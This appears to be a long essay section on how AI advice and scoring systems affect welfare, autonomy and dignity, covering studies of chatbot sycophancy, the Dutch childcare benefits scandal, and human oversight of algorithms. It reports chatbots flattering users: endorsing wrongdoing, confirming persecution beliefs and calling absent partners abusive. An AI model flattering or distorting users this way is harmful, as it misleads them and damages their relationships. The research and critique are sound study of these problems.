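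The answers rarely sound like flattery. When one user asked about having pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a chatbot replied that his actions "seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship (Stanford University, 2026). The Decoder describes someone who left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to such a park are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

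Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four situations from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users about as often as leading commercial products do, and another to disapprove. The table shows the effect of the endorsing version relative to the critical one, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

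| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying tone | Imagined conflict, varying stated source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

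The researchers also asked participants to write to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault in their letters, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. An exploratory analysis suggests this is partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

A friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that the advice came from an AI rather than a human made them trust it less, but also had no significant effect on either measure. Labels saying "written by AI" are therefore unlikely to solve the problem. The result for tone suggests that developers could keep a chatbot's warmth and remove only the undeserved approval.

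These effects are hard to interpret because no group received neutral advice. The researchers tried to write neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. Part of each difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than endorsement making them more confident. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame, so the critical chatbot may have misled some participants who were in the right. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because a large group of outsiders had already judged them, but the participants had nothing at stake. The experiments also measured intentions immediately after the advice, so we don't know how many people later acted on them.

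Critics have also asked whether strangers on the internet are the right people to compare a chatbot with. In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng questioned the method but agreed that training on user preferences predictably produces sycophancy. Cheng and her colleagues replied, under the same title, that no single human comparison is perfect because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants at once. They chose uninvolved outsiders because users often treat a chatbot as a neutral source. The reply does not settle whether close friends would agree with users more or less often than strangers do. A chatbot that sides with users as often as their close friends do would still not give an outside opinion to people who wanted one.

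### Distortion in real conversations

Experiments that use conflicts chosen by researchers can't show how often bad advice occurs in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. Few outsiders could have obtained such data, but readers have to rely on the company's staff and tools for the results.

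The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really theirs, or act in ways that do not fit their values. Their example is someone who must decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might distort her view of reality by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland. It might instead distort her value judgement by pressuring her into thinking that economic needs matter more than the trees. Even if she understands the facts and cares about the forest, her action would be distorted if she submitted a public comment written by the chatbot that does not express her position.

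About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for each of the other two distortions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three was more common when people discussed relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than when they worked on software (under 1%).

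Sycophantic agreement was the most common way a conversation could distort someone's view of reality. Claude agreed with some users that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and they treated each confirmation as further proof. It also labelled users' partners narcissistic or abusive without ever having met them. When other users asked for complete romantic messages, Claude wrote them, emojis included, and told the users to wait three or four hours before sending them.

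These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. The researchers could rarely see what users valued or what they did next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that people had adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018% they found signs that people had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Some users returned to say they regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to tell the chatbot.

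Claude models also did the classifying. On a test set, over 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. A classifier could meet that standard and still often confuse moderate cases with severe ones. The study therefore gives a good idea of what these conversations are like, but only a rough estimate of how common they are.

The researchers next looked at more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were also above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when people had acted against their own values, partly because the researchers identified many of those cases by the regret users expressed.

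This pattern shows a limit of using approval to measure advice. A person who regrets a message can give it a thumbs down, but someone the chatbot has persuaded of a conspiracy will probably be grateful. The comparison does not prove that distortion caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated better answers. They may have liked long conversations about their own lives.

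### What newer training adds to ratings

According to Sharma and colleagues, developers still rely heavily on human ratings but now often add training examples generated from written descriptions of how a model should behave, which some companies call constitutions. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for training that uses explicit rules or supervision by other models, because such training need not inherit the raters' preference for agreement. This seems likely to help where a rule is easy to apply. But to apply a rule against flattery, a person or model still has to judge whether praise for a plan is flattery or deserved.

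Sharma and colleagues tested whether a recent preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, would reward the distortions they had found. They wrote 360 prompts designed to bring these out, for instance by asking Claude to make a moral decision for the user, and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected the answers that the model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of distorting answers. Users had rated such conversations more favourably, whereas the preference model neither strongly favoured nor discouraged them, so a developer who wanted fewer of them would need to train for that separately. The program that classified the answers was unreliable and sometimes put nearly identical ones into different categories.

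Cheng and colleagues had posted a first version of their results by October 2025, and developers have since replaced the models they tested. It is uncertain whether later models are less sycophantic overall. OpenAI reported at GPT-5's launch in August 2025 that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. But this was the company's own test, and prompts that openly invite flattery may not resemble a long conversation about a marriage.

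In the conversations that Claude's users rated, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the researchers do not attribute the trend to any model. The rise continued gradually over several months, and users were also disclosing more about their difficulties, perhaps because they had grown used to confiding in a chatbot. As chatbots made fewer simple errors, complaints about those errors may also have become rarer, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of those rated.

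### Feedback that comes too early

Even raters with no bias towards agreement would have to judge most advice before anyone knew how it turned out. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, call the reliance on such judgements "alignment myopia". They argue that developers treat what users prefer in the moment as a guide to what will benefit them over time, although an answer that feels good today may do harm if someone receives similar answers every day for a year. Someone who keeps asking a chatbot instead of thinking decisions through may slowly lose confidence in their own judgement, which ratings of single answers would not measure.

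Denton and her colleagues at Google support this with a review of other people's research, not a new experiment. They cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists worked faster with AI but gradually lost expertise, and research suggesting that constant affirmation from a chatbot can make human relationships feel more tiring. They acknowledge that training is not the only cause of such effects.

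The argument is plausible, but the evidence supports only part of it. The cancer specialists might have lost the same skills by relying on an AI that never flattered anyone, because people lose skills they don't practise. Their loss is a long-term harm of using AI, but it doesn't show that training on quick ratings made the harm worse. Researchers could test this better by training one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings that users gave weeks later, then comparing how the two groups of users were doing. Denton and colleagues report no such test. They point out that long-term effects are hard to trace to a particular chatbot behaviour, and that developers usually get the evidence after they have finished training the model.

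Optimising for longer-term outcomes would not help if developers still measured the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues note that recommender companies responded to the problems with optimising for clicks by optimising for long-term value instead, but mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back. In the study by Cheng and her colleagues, participants who received sycophantic advice were more willing to come back. A company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with return visits could therefore still reward sycophancy, and it would also have a reason to prefer users who could not manage without the product.

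Denton and colleagues do not want developers to replace people's immediate preferences with one fixed idea of a good life, which they recognise would be paternalistic because cultures and individuals disagree about well-being. Asking people later whether they are glad they took the advice would leave the judgement with them, although someone who ended a friendship on a chatbot's advice may never find out what the friend would have said.

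### When following advice is a free choice

Many people have good reasons to ask a chatbot for advice. Denton and colleagues cite research finding that AI companions reduced loneliness, and that rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot made people more confident in the real one. They think such practice may be especially useful to people with anxiety, or to those who would face stigma for seeing a therapist. Companions seem to do the most good for people who already have some friends. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of longer-term use that found no discernible lasting benefit to users' well-being. This isn't evidence of harm, and people can value a chatbot's company at the time even if it doesn't make them happier a month later.

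Relying on a chatbot does not in itself make someone less autonomous. Sharma and colleagues are concerned about deference only when it leads people to false beliefs or to choices that do not fit their values. They compare losing some skills to AI with losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. They also accept that safety should come first in an acute crisis. If a woman says that her partner has just tried to strangle her, a chatbot should tell her how to get help rather than ask her to reflect on what she values in a relationship.

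They are stricter about values. They think each person has to discover his or her own, and that a chatbot risks disempowering users if it substitutes its judgement for theirs, however good its intentions. This may be too strict, since people have always taken moral advice from priests and older relatives, and often think better of a decision because someone they trust advised it. If a user asks Claude whether she treated her brother unfairly and accepts the answer after considering it, she has used her own judgement. The risk of disempowerment is greater if she asks the same question every week and never considers the answer.

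A woman who knows she writes cruel messages when tired might ask a chatbot to draft a reply to her former husband, then send it unchanged. A researcher who saw only the conversation could reasonably record a potential distortion of her action, because she let the chatbot write a message that mattered. But she is acting on a desire she endorses, like a drinker who gives a friend the car keys before a party. Her plan depends on the chatbot disagreeing with her when necessary. If it has learned to please her, it may produce a more elegant version of the cruel message. She may not notice, since participants in the experiments often described sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

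## What human dignity adds to welfare and autonomy

People can ignore a chatbot's advice, but when a tax office or hospital scores them, they usually don't see the recommendation. A wrong recommendation can reduce their welfare by depriving them of money or treatment. Many philosophers and some courts believe that even an accurate one can wrong them by violating their dignity. They mean several different things by dignity, and each meaning rules out different uses of a score.

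### Four senses of dignity

Immanuel Kant argued that a thing with a price can be exchanged for something of equal value, but a human being has dignity, a worth that nothing can replace. People must therefore treat one another "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Using someone partly as a means need not wrong them. For example, a hospital that ranks patients for scarce beds uses facts about each patient partly to benefit the others. Orwat (2024), in *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity*, reports a test that the philosopher Peter Schaber draws from Kant: we treat people merely as means if we treat them in a way they could not reasonably consent to. A benefits claimant could reasonably consent to a check for errors, but not to a system that picks out people like her because they tend to repay without arguing.

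Dignity is also a legal status. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court holds that everyone has it, whatever their characteristics, achievements or social position. In a 1969 decision on a population survey, the court ruled that the state may not make a human being a mere object of its action, or catalogue someone's entire personality. Lawyers call this rule the "object formula". It makes a complete profile of a citizen objectionable even if the state uses the profile only to offer help. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions partly for the same reason, though with wide exceptions. But the formula gives no test for when an ordinary score treats a person as an object. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2022) concludes that nobody has yet worked out the criteria a regulator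 would need.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) distinguishes the worth people have whether or not anyone acknowledges it from dignity as recognition, which requires others to respect what is particular about each person. An office denies a claimant recognition if it treats him as a typical member of his category when he has something relevant to say about his own case.

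Dignity can also mean freedom from humiliation. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, whom Orwat discusses, argues that discrimination is wrong when it degrades people by expressing disregard for their equal moral worth. On this view, an office that puts a fraud warning on a family's file because of the parents' nationality wrongs the family, even if no official ever acts on the warning.

An office can respect dignity in one sense and violate it in another. An official who listens to a claimant's whole story can still humiliate her by calling her a liar in front of the waiting room. An official who sends her a polite standard letter avoids humiliating her, but may have ignored a fact that should have changed the decision.

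### The argument for individual consideration

The main argument against deciding by score relies on dignity as recognition:

1. A score built from other people's data ignores the individual.
2. Anyone who makes a decision with serious consequences for a person owes that person consideration as an individual.
3. Therefore, anyone who makes such a decision on the score alone violates the person's dignity.

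Orwat supports the claim that scores ignore individuals by explaining how a "prediction" is usually made. The system places this particular woman in a category and assumes that she will do what others in it have done, without examining how she herself is likely to behave. Orwat and his co-authors describe a case about automated credit decisions in which a Finnish equality tribunal raised this objection, holding that statistics about other people were an inadequate basis for judging one applicant's creditworthiness.

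A prediction based on other people's cases can still be informative about an individual. Allegheny County's child-welfare tool took its weights from past cases, but it applied them to facts about the family in question. A surgeon who tells a patient that an operation usually works is also relying on what happened to others, and the patient would not want her to ignore it. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a philosophical paper on leaving decisions to AI, goes too far in claiming that probability gives us no information about any individual case. A man who learns that 95% of patients like him survive has good reason to feel relieved.

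A score reflects only the facts its designers listed. Cen and Raghavan point out that a judge can respond to unexpected information, such as the fact that a defendant has dependants, while most data-driven rules have fixed inputs. A family that is unusual in some unlisted way will get the same score as families whose listed facts match its own.

Adding more inputs helps only up to a point. Each extra detail leaves fewer past cases that match the person, so the prediction may rest on less evidence. Collecting the details also means watching people more closely, which threatens dignity in the legal sense, so Orwat wants the people concerned to control such data. No amount of data can settle what a person will choose to do, since a student, for example, may work harder than every earlier student with the same marks.

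The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson has proposed a more exact test of whether a decision treats someone as an individual. As Orwat presents it, the decision-maker must give proper weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how the person has shaped her own life, and must not judge her choices in a way that belittles her ability to make them for herself. A landlord fails this test if he rejects a tenant because people in her postcode often fall behind with the rent, even though she has offered him ten years of rent receipts. He may pass it if he uses a score in which her own payment record counts heavily.

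The duty of individual consideration also needs narrowing, because most people accept that a landlord may ban pets without assessing each tenant's dog. Courts have insisted on individual consideration where the stakes are highest. In 1976 the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences, holding that a court must first consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. In 2012 it applied similar reasoning to juveniles facing life in prison without parole. Most decisions that use scores, such as those about loans, jobs and benefits, have higher stakes than a pet ban but lower stakes than a death sentence.

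### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan propose a principle that covers this whole range. They argue that people have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule, so a decision-maker may not presume that the rule suits a particular person, however accurate it is on average. Before acting on the rule in a way that harms someone, the decision-maker must take enough care to exclude the possibility that the person is an exception. How much care is enough depends on how much harm the decision could do, how far the rule accounts for the person's circumstances, and how uncertain its prediction remains. A brief check may be enough when the possible harm is slight, but when it is serious, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception until there are good grounds to think otherwise.

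They treat uncertainty separately because even a rule that uses every available fact can leave too much of it. In their extreme example, an official must decide whether to confine a newborn for life based on a prediction of whether the child will commit murder. Even if the official knew everything that can be known at birth, the prediction would be far too uncertain to justify the harm.

The right is to a decision made with proper care, so a careful judge could make a mistake without violating it. A judge who chose sentences by tossing a coin would violate it every time, even when the sentence happened to be correct. This is useful because people often cannot prove that a decision about them was mistaken. A defendant who is refused bail, for instance, can never show that he would have turned up for his trial.

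Cen and Raghavan would let people enforce the right through a procedure modelled on American employment discrimination law. The person first shows that the decision-maker neglected the possible harm, her circumstances or the uncertainty. The organisation can answer that a better procedure would have cost too much or done disproportionate harm to others, and she can reply by describing a better procedure that would do neither.

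Cen and Raghavan contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison after consulting a risk score whose method was secret. The state's supreme court rejected his complaint in 2016, partly because he could have checked the facts about himself that went into the score. But correct facts would not show that the formula suited him. They object that the court relied on the tool's general accuracy and left Loomis with an enormous burden of proof.

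Cen and Raghavan accept that human judges and caseworkers generalise too, but argue that a widely used program repeats the same mistake wherever it is used, while people's mistakes vary. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about six in a million. If all ten use one program with the same error rate, the chance is 30%. The difference is smaller in practice because real employers share some prejudices, but a program as accurate as a typical employer can still lead every employer that uses it to reject the same suitable applicant.

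People can also bend a rule when it doesn't fit the case. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues (2020) report on workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants thought that AI did mechanical tasks well but was largely incapable of morally complex judgement. They feared losing what the researchers call "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. The workshops were small and used hypothetical cases, so they are evidence of what people expect, not of how real systems treat them. Negotiation also favours people who are confident and fluent in the official's language, and a fixed rule can protect everyone else.

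### A benefits system without hearings

Defenders of scoring also argue that if a score is more accurate than the decision-makers it replaces, refusing to rely on it will harm more people, and those people have dignity too.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a town for hardship grants, and 500 of them are in serious need. Caseworkers interview everyone. Their salaries use part of the budget, so the town can pay only 400 grants, of which 300 reach people in need. The town then replaces the interviews with a scoring system. It can now pay 500 grants, of which 425 reach people in need. An official approves the system's recommendations without opening the files. Refused applicants get a one-sentence letter that gives them no reasons and no chance to reply.

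Average welfare has risen, and the number of needy people who get nothing has fallen from 200 to 75. One of the 75 is a widow whose file still lists her late husband's wages. She could correct the mistake in a minute if anyone told her about it.

Bringing back the interviews for the sake of dignity would be hard to defend. Every applicant could talk to a caseworker, but another 125 people in need would go without help. Some of them might lose their homes, which is a worse indignity than an impersonal letter. But the town could also keep using the score and offer reasons and a short hearing to anyone it refuses. Suppose paying for the hearings takes away exactly as many grants from needy people as the hearings win back. Average welfare would be the same with or without the hearings, but they would still be worth having, because the town would be answering to the people it refused instead of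 merely sorting them. Dignity can therefore give the town a reason to act even when acting would not raise average welfare.

Some critics would say that respect for autonomy already supplies this reason. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 2003 that dignity is a useless concept in medical ethics because it means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. Reasons and hearings do help people run their own lives. The widow can correct her file, and an applicant who learns that he earns slightly too much for a grant can stop counting on it. Cen and Raghavan concede part of the criticism. They find dignity too malleable to settle cases by itself, since people have invoked it on opposing sides, so they propose a more specific right.

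Autonomy doesn't explain every wrong, though. Suppose the official writes on the file of a man with advanced dementia that people like him are a waste of money. The man will never read the note, and it doesn't interfere with any plan of his, but writing it still wrongs him. Macklin could reply that the official fails to respect him as a person. But if respect for persons includes acknowledging the equal worth of someone who can no longer make choices, the dispute is mostly about which word to use.

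Autonomy also does not easily explain why someone might deserve a human decision when a machine would reach the same one. Susienka argues that a judge or doctor who makes a life-changing decision should "bear the moral weight" of it, by personally endorsing it and understanding what it means for that person's life. Someone who only passes on a program's output does not do this, even if the output is correct. In her view, the decision then lacks "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people deserve simply as human moral agents. She also doubts that letting a human overrule the program would be enough, because reviewers are under pressure to agree with it.

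The legal scholars Mario Martini and David Nink ask for less than Susienka. In Orwat's account, they think an automated decision violates dignity only if it harms someone without giving that person an adequate way to contest it. The authority should tell people that it used an automated procedure, explain the main reasons on request, and let them state their view and obtain a review. The town fails even this test. If it offered reasons and hearings, it would satisfy Martini and Nink but probably not Susienka.

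Their standard seems a reasonable minimum for a hardship grant. Susienka's is more convincing for a prison sentence, where the harm is much greater and the judge already has a duty to the defendant. Orwat warns that a right to object does little for people who don't know that a computer assessed them, or who find objecting too burdensome. The town should therefore send its reasons without waiting for a request.

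These objections narrow the conclusion. Acting on a score alone violates a person's dignity when the decision could do serious harm and the person has no real chance to show that the score is a poor guide to their case.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch Tax Authority fell far short of even the less demanding standard. A 2004 law created a childcare benefit for working parents, and the Tax Authority was responsible for paying it and preventing fraud. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) examines how parliament and the courts failed to stop the scandal. It explains that parents received advances based on estimates, which the authority later corrected. Legislators knew that parents would make mistakes but deliberately left them to bear the risk. They also omitted a hardship clause, which would have let officials soften a decision with unreasonable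 results. The Council of State, the government's main legal adviser, had warned that such a clause was crucial to prevent "grave injustices".

By 2010 politicians were worried about the scheme's cost and vulnerability to fraud. In 2013 a large fraud involving a Bulgarian criminal organisation led them to make enforcement much harsher.

In the same year the Tax Authority introduced a model that scored applications by the risk that they were incorrect and possibly fraudulent. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, applicants without Dutch nationality got higher scores. Bouwmeester, drawing on an official advisory committee, says the risk indicator was whether an applicant held a second nationality. Either way, the model counted nationality against parents, though it was no evidence of how they had behaved. The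 model also adjusted itself over time, which Amnesty argues reinforced the bias.

When the model flagged someone, a civil servant had to review the case by hand but received no information about why the score was high, and so could not check the grounds for suspicion. Amnesty reports that parents the authority identified as fraudsters asked for years what they had done wrong and got no answer.

The authority stopped payments and demanded back the full benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, even for a simple administrative error. It could add a fine of up to 100% of the supposed fraud. Families fell into debt and lost jobs and homes, and some broke up. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision* quotes the committee's chair, Michiel van Nispen, on letters demanding repayment of €125,000 within a short period. Bouwmeester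 reports that the authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018.

A parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. According to Bouwmeester's summary, the committee concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised the legislature for passing a "tough as nails" law that could not do justice to individual circumstances. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

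A second committee investigated how this could have happened. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (roughly "Blind to people and the law", 2024) blames all three branches of government. The cabinet drafted bad laws and parliament passed them. Members of parliament and journalists pushed for a tough approach to fraud. Government agencies acted unlawfully, and the administrative courts knew that the results were devastating but did not protect people. The money agencies recovered gave them an incentive to look for more fraud, even where there was none. The committee warned that these patterns persisted and that it could happen again.

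### What the model contributed

Amnesty's account puts the algorithm at the centre of the scandal, while the 2024 report treats risk scores as one cause among several. Two hypothetical cases help to separate the causes. If the authority had used the same model but the law had required parents to repay only what they had received by mistake, far fewer families would have been ruined. Parents of foreign nationality would still have faced more investigations, which is discrimination. If the law had stayed the same but the authority had chosen whom to check at random, it would still have ruined families over small errors, but nationality would not have made some of them more likely to be targeted.

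The model therefore influenced which families the authority selected, but how badly a selected family suffered depended mostly on the law and the officials who applied it. The model also did harm because officials could not see the reasons for its scores, which made baseless suspicions harder to notice. This fits the 2024 report's finding that "unsubstantiated risk scores" made the negative effects on people worse. The report's English summary does not give the number of victims whom the model had flagged, so we cannot use it to estimate the model's share of the harm.

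Responsibility for the rest is also in dispute. Bouwmeester notes that some legal scholars think the law was draconian, while others argue that it allowed the authority and the courts to reduce disproportionate demands. If the second group is right, officials and judges applied the law more harshly than they had to.

The case involved all four senses of dignity. The authority had a financial motive to pursue people regardless of what they had done, and it violated their legal rights to privacy and equal treatment. It gave little or no weight to individual circumstances, and it called people fraudsters when they had made small mistakes. One victim told the 2024 committee that they felt ashamed and that most people around them still did not know what had happened. Counting only lost welfare would include that shame, but it would not explain why the state owed this person both money and an admission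 that the accusation was false.

### Redress

About 69,000 people applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), a Dutch government announcement from March, states that the authorities have recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims and have now assessed all of these victims. Each recognised parent gets back the money the state wrongly recovered and receives at least €30,000 in compensation, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). In February about 7,400 parents had objections pending against their assessments. By March about 19,000 had claimed compensation for further losses, such as a home or a job, and 3,300 of them had received it.

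Considering each person individually has proved slow. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a commission that assesses each person's actual losses, and it would have needed another 15 years to reach them all. The government asked them to switch to one of two faster routes that mostly pay standard amounts. One is an online service, MijnHerstel, which can produce an offer within a month. The other is a foundation, Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, which first listens to the parent's story and takes about three months.

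Both routes use the same rules to value losses, yet four in five parents choose the foundation, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. They may distrust a government website or expect more help from the foundation, but their choice is also consistent with many of them wanting a hearing as well as the money. Choosing the foundation leads to delay, because it completes only about 300 cases a month. The responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, told parliament in September 2026 that it must complete at least 675 a month for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027.

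The compensation scheme may also have made large errors in the opposite direction. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC in which seven people closely involved in the assessments said the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings, and help for real victims took longer as a result. The ministry is not asking for the money back. If the sources are right, at most about 23,000 of the recognised parents were genuine victims, close to the earlier estimate of 26,000.

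In October 2026 the government sent parliament a bill to amend the compensation law. Enneking (2026) reports in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* that the bill clarifies the steps, deadlines and support for parents who seek help from their municipality, and gives parents living abroad the same terms as those in the Netherlands.

A court in The Hague then ruled, on 25 November 2026, that the state was liable for harm to three children of one victim, who had faced demands of more than €200,000, part of them justified. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, gives the details. The state seized part of the mother's wages for about five years, and she testified that she had twice lost her home because of the debts. She eventually received €197,092, while the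 children got between €6,000 and €8,000 each from a scheme that pays fixed sums by age.

The court held that the rules on childcare benefit protect the parent who claims it, not the children. But the state must consider children's interests in every decision that affects them, and it could have foreseen that its demands would hit the whole family. The court found that the state had taken too little account of these three children. It regarded the family as exceptional, so other children will have to show that the state was careless towards them in particular, and which of their losses the scandal caused. On 3 December, three members of parliament put written questions about the ruling to the government (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

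## What oversight needs in order to correct a recommender

The Dutch Tax Authority had an official check each application that its model flagged, but nobody told the official why the score was high. A human check therefore guarantees little by itself. To correct a recommender, people must be able to see that something is wrong and understand the cause. They also need the power to change the outcome and a motive to use it.

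Philosophers have proposed a similar list. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sterz and colleagues require an effective overseer to have "causal power", "epistemic access", "self-control" and "fitting intentions". Epistemic access includes both seeing a fault and understanding it. It helps to separate these, because a reviewer may notice that a refusal looks odd without knowing what produced it. Self-control means being fit to do the job, for example not exhausted or drunk.

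The same conditions apply to the developers who set the objective and to authorities outside the company. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides oversight into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of the system's performance over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts.

| Condition | Reviewer of one case | Developer | Outside authority |
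|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the fault | Has facts about the person that the system lacks | Measures harm as well as engagement | Can obtain the company's data |
| Understanding it | Knows what produced the score | Can trace the harm to an objective or a weight | Has staff who can test the company's explanation |
| Power | Can overrule the system | Can change the objective or stop a launch | Can order changes or impose penalties |
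| Motive | Has time to disagree and isn't punished for it | Gains something by reducing harm | Answers to the public and not to the company |

People at one level of a system often cannot repair a fault that began at another. In the American hospital system that used cost as a proxy for need, doctors who reviewed individual patients reduced the racial gap only slightly. They could admit a particular patient but could not change what the tool predicted.

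Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, an organisation can't cite a reviewer's job title as proof that its oversight works.

### How well reviewers catch errors

Experiments on automation bias test whether people notice bad advice when they are free to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, they made 12 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* gives these results:

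| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of the cases with misleading suggestions wrong. The figures may not apply to hospitals, because the researchers invented the suggestions and chose the error rate. Radiologists might learn to distrust such an unreliable tool if they worked with it every day, but they might stop looking for errors if the tool was almost always right.

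Deference can also depend on the kind of mistake. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and attributed the score to either a person or an AI system. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought a person had. When the score was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference.

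Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) reports that, among more than 1,300 Greek teachers, those least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade were younger, had postgraduate degrees or described themselves as confident with technology. If officials and insurers react the same way, they will defer most to wrongful refusals, the errors claimants most need them to catch.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of general-purpose AI that over 100 experts helped to prepare, cites a larger experiment with 2,784 participants. It reports that participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when correcting took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. This summary is accurate, but the experiment's full results are less discouraging about the effect of effort.

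In that experiment, which Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Bias in the Loop*, participants checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves. They randomly varied whether participants who rejected a figure also had to enter the correct one, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a £0.75 bonus. They then measured performance on the next seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

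People who had to type a replacement made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who only had to click "incorrect", and the difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra effort therefore changed which mistakes people made without making them less accurate overall. It would do more harm in a job where missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

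Neither the bonus nor the early errors made a meaningful difference. Motive may still matter, since the bonus was small and most people had no chance of winning it. An employee who may lose her job for disagreeing with the software has a much stronger incentive. The result about attitudes is less certain than the others, because fewer than half of the participants completed the attitude survey, and a correlation cannot show that scepticism made people more accurate.

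Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules about which emissions count. A reviewer who checks a risk score may likewise notice a wrong date of birth, but is much less likely to notice that the score predicts the wrong outcome.

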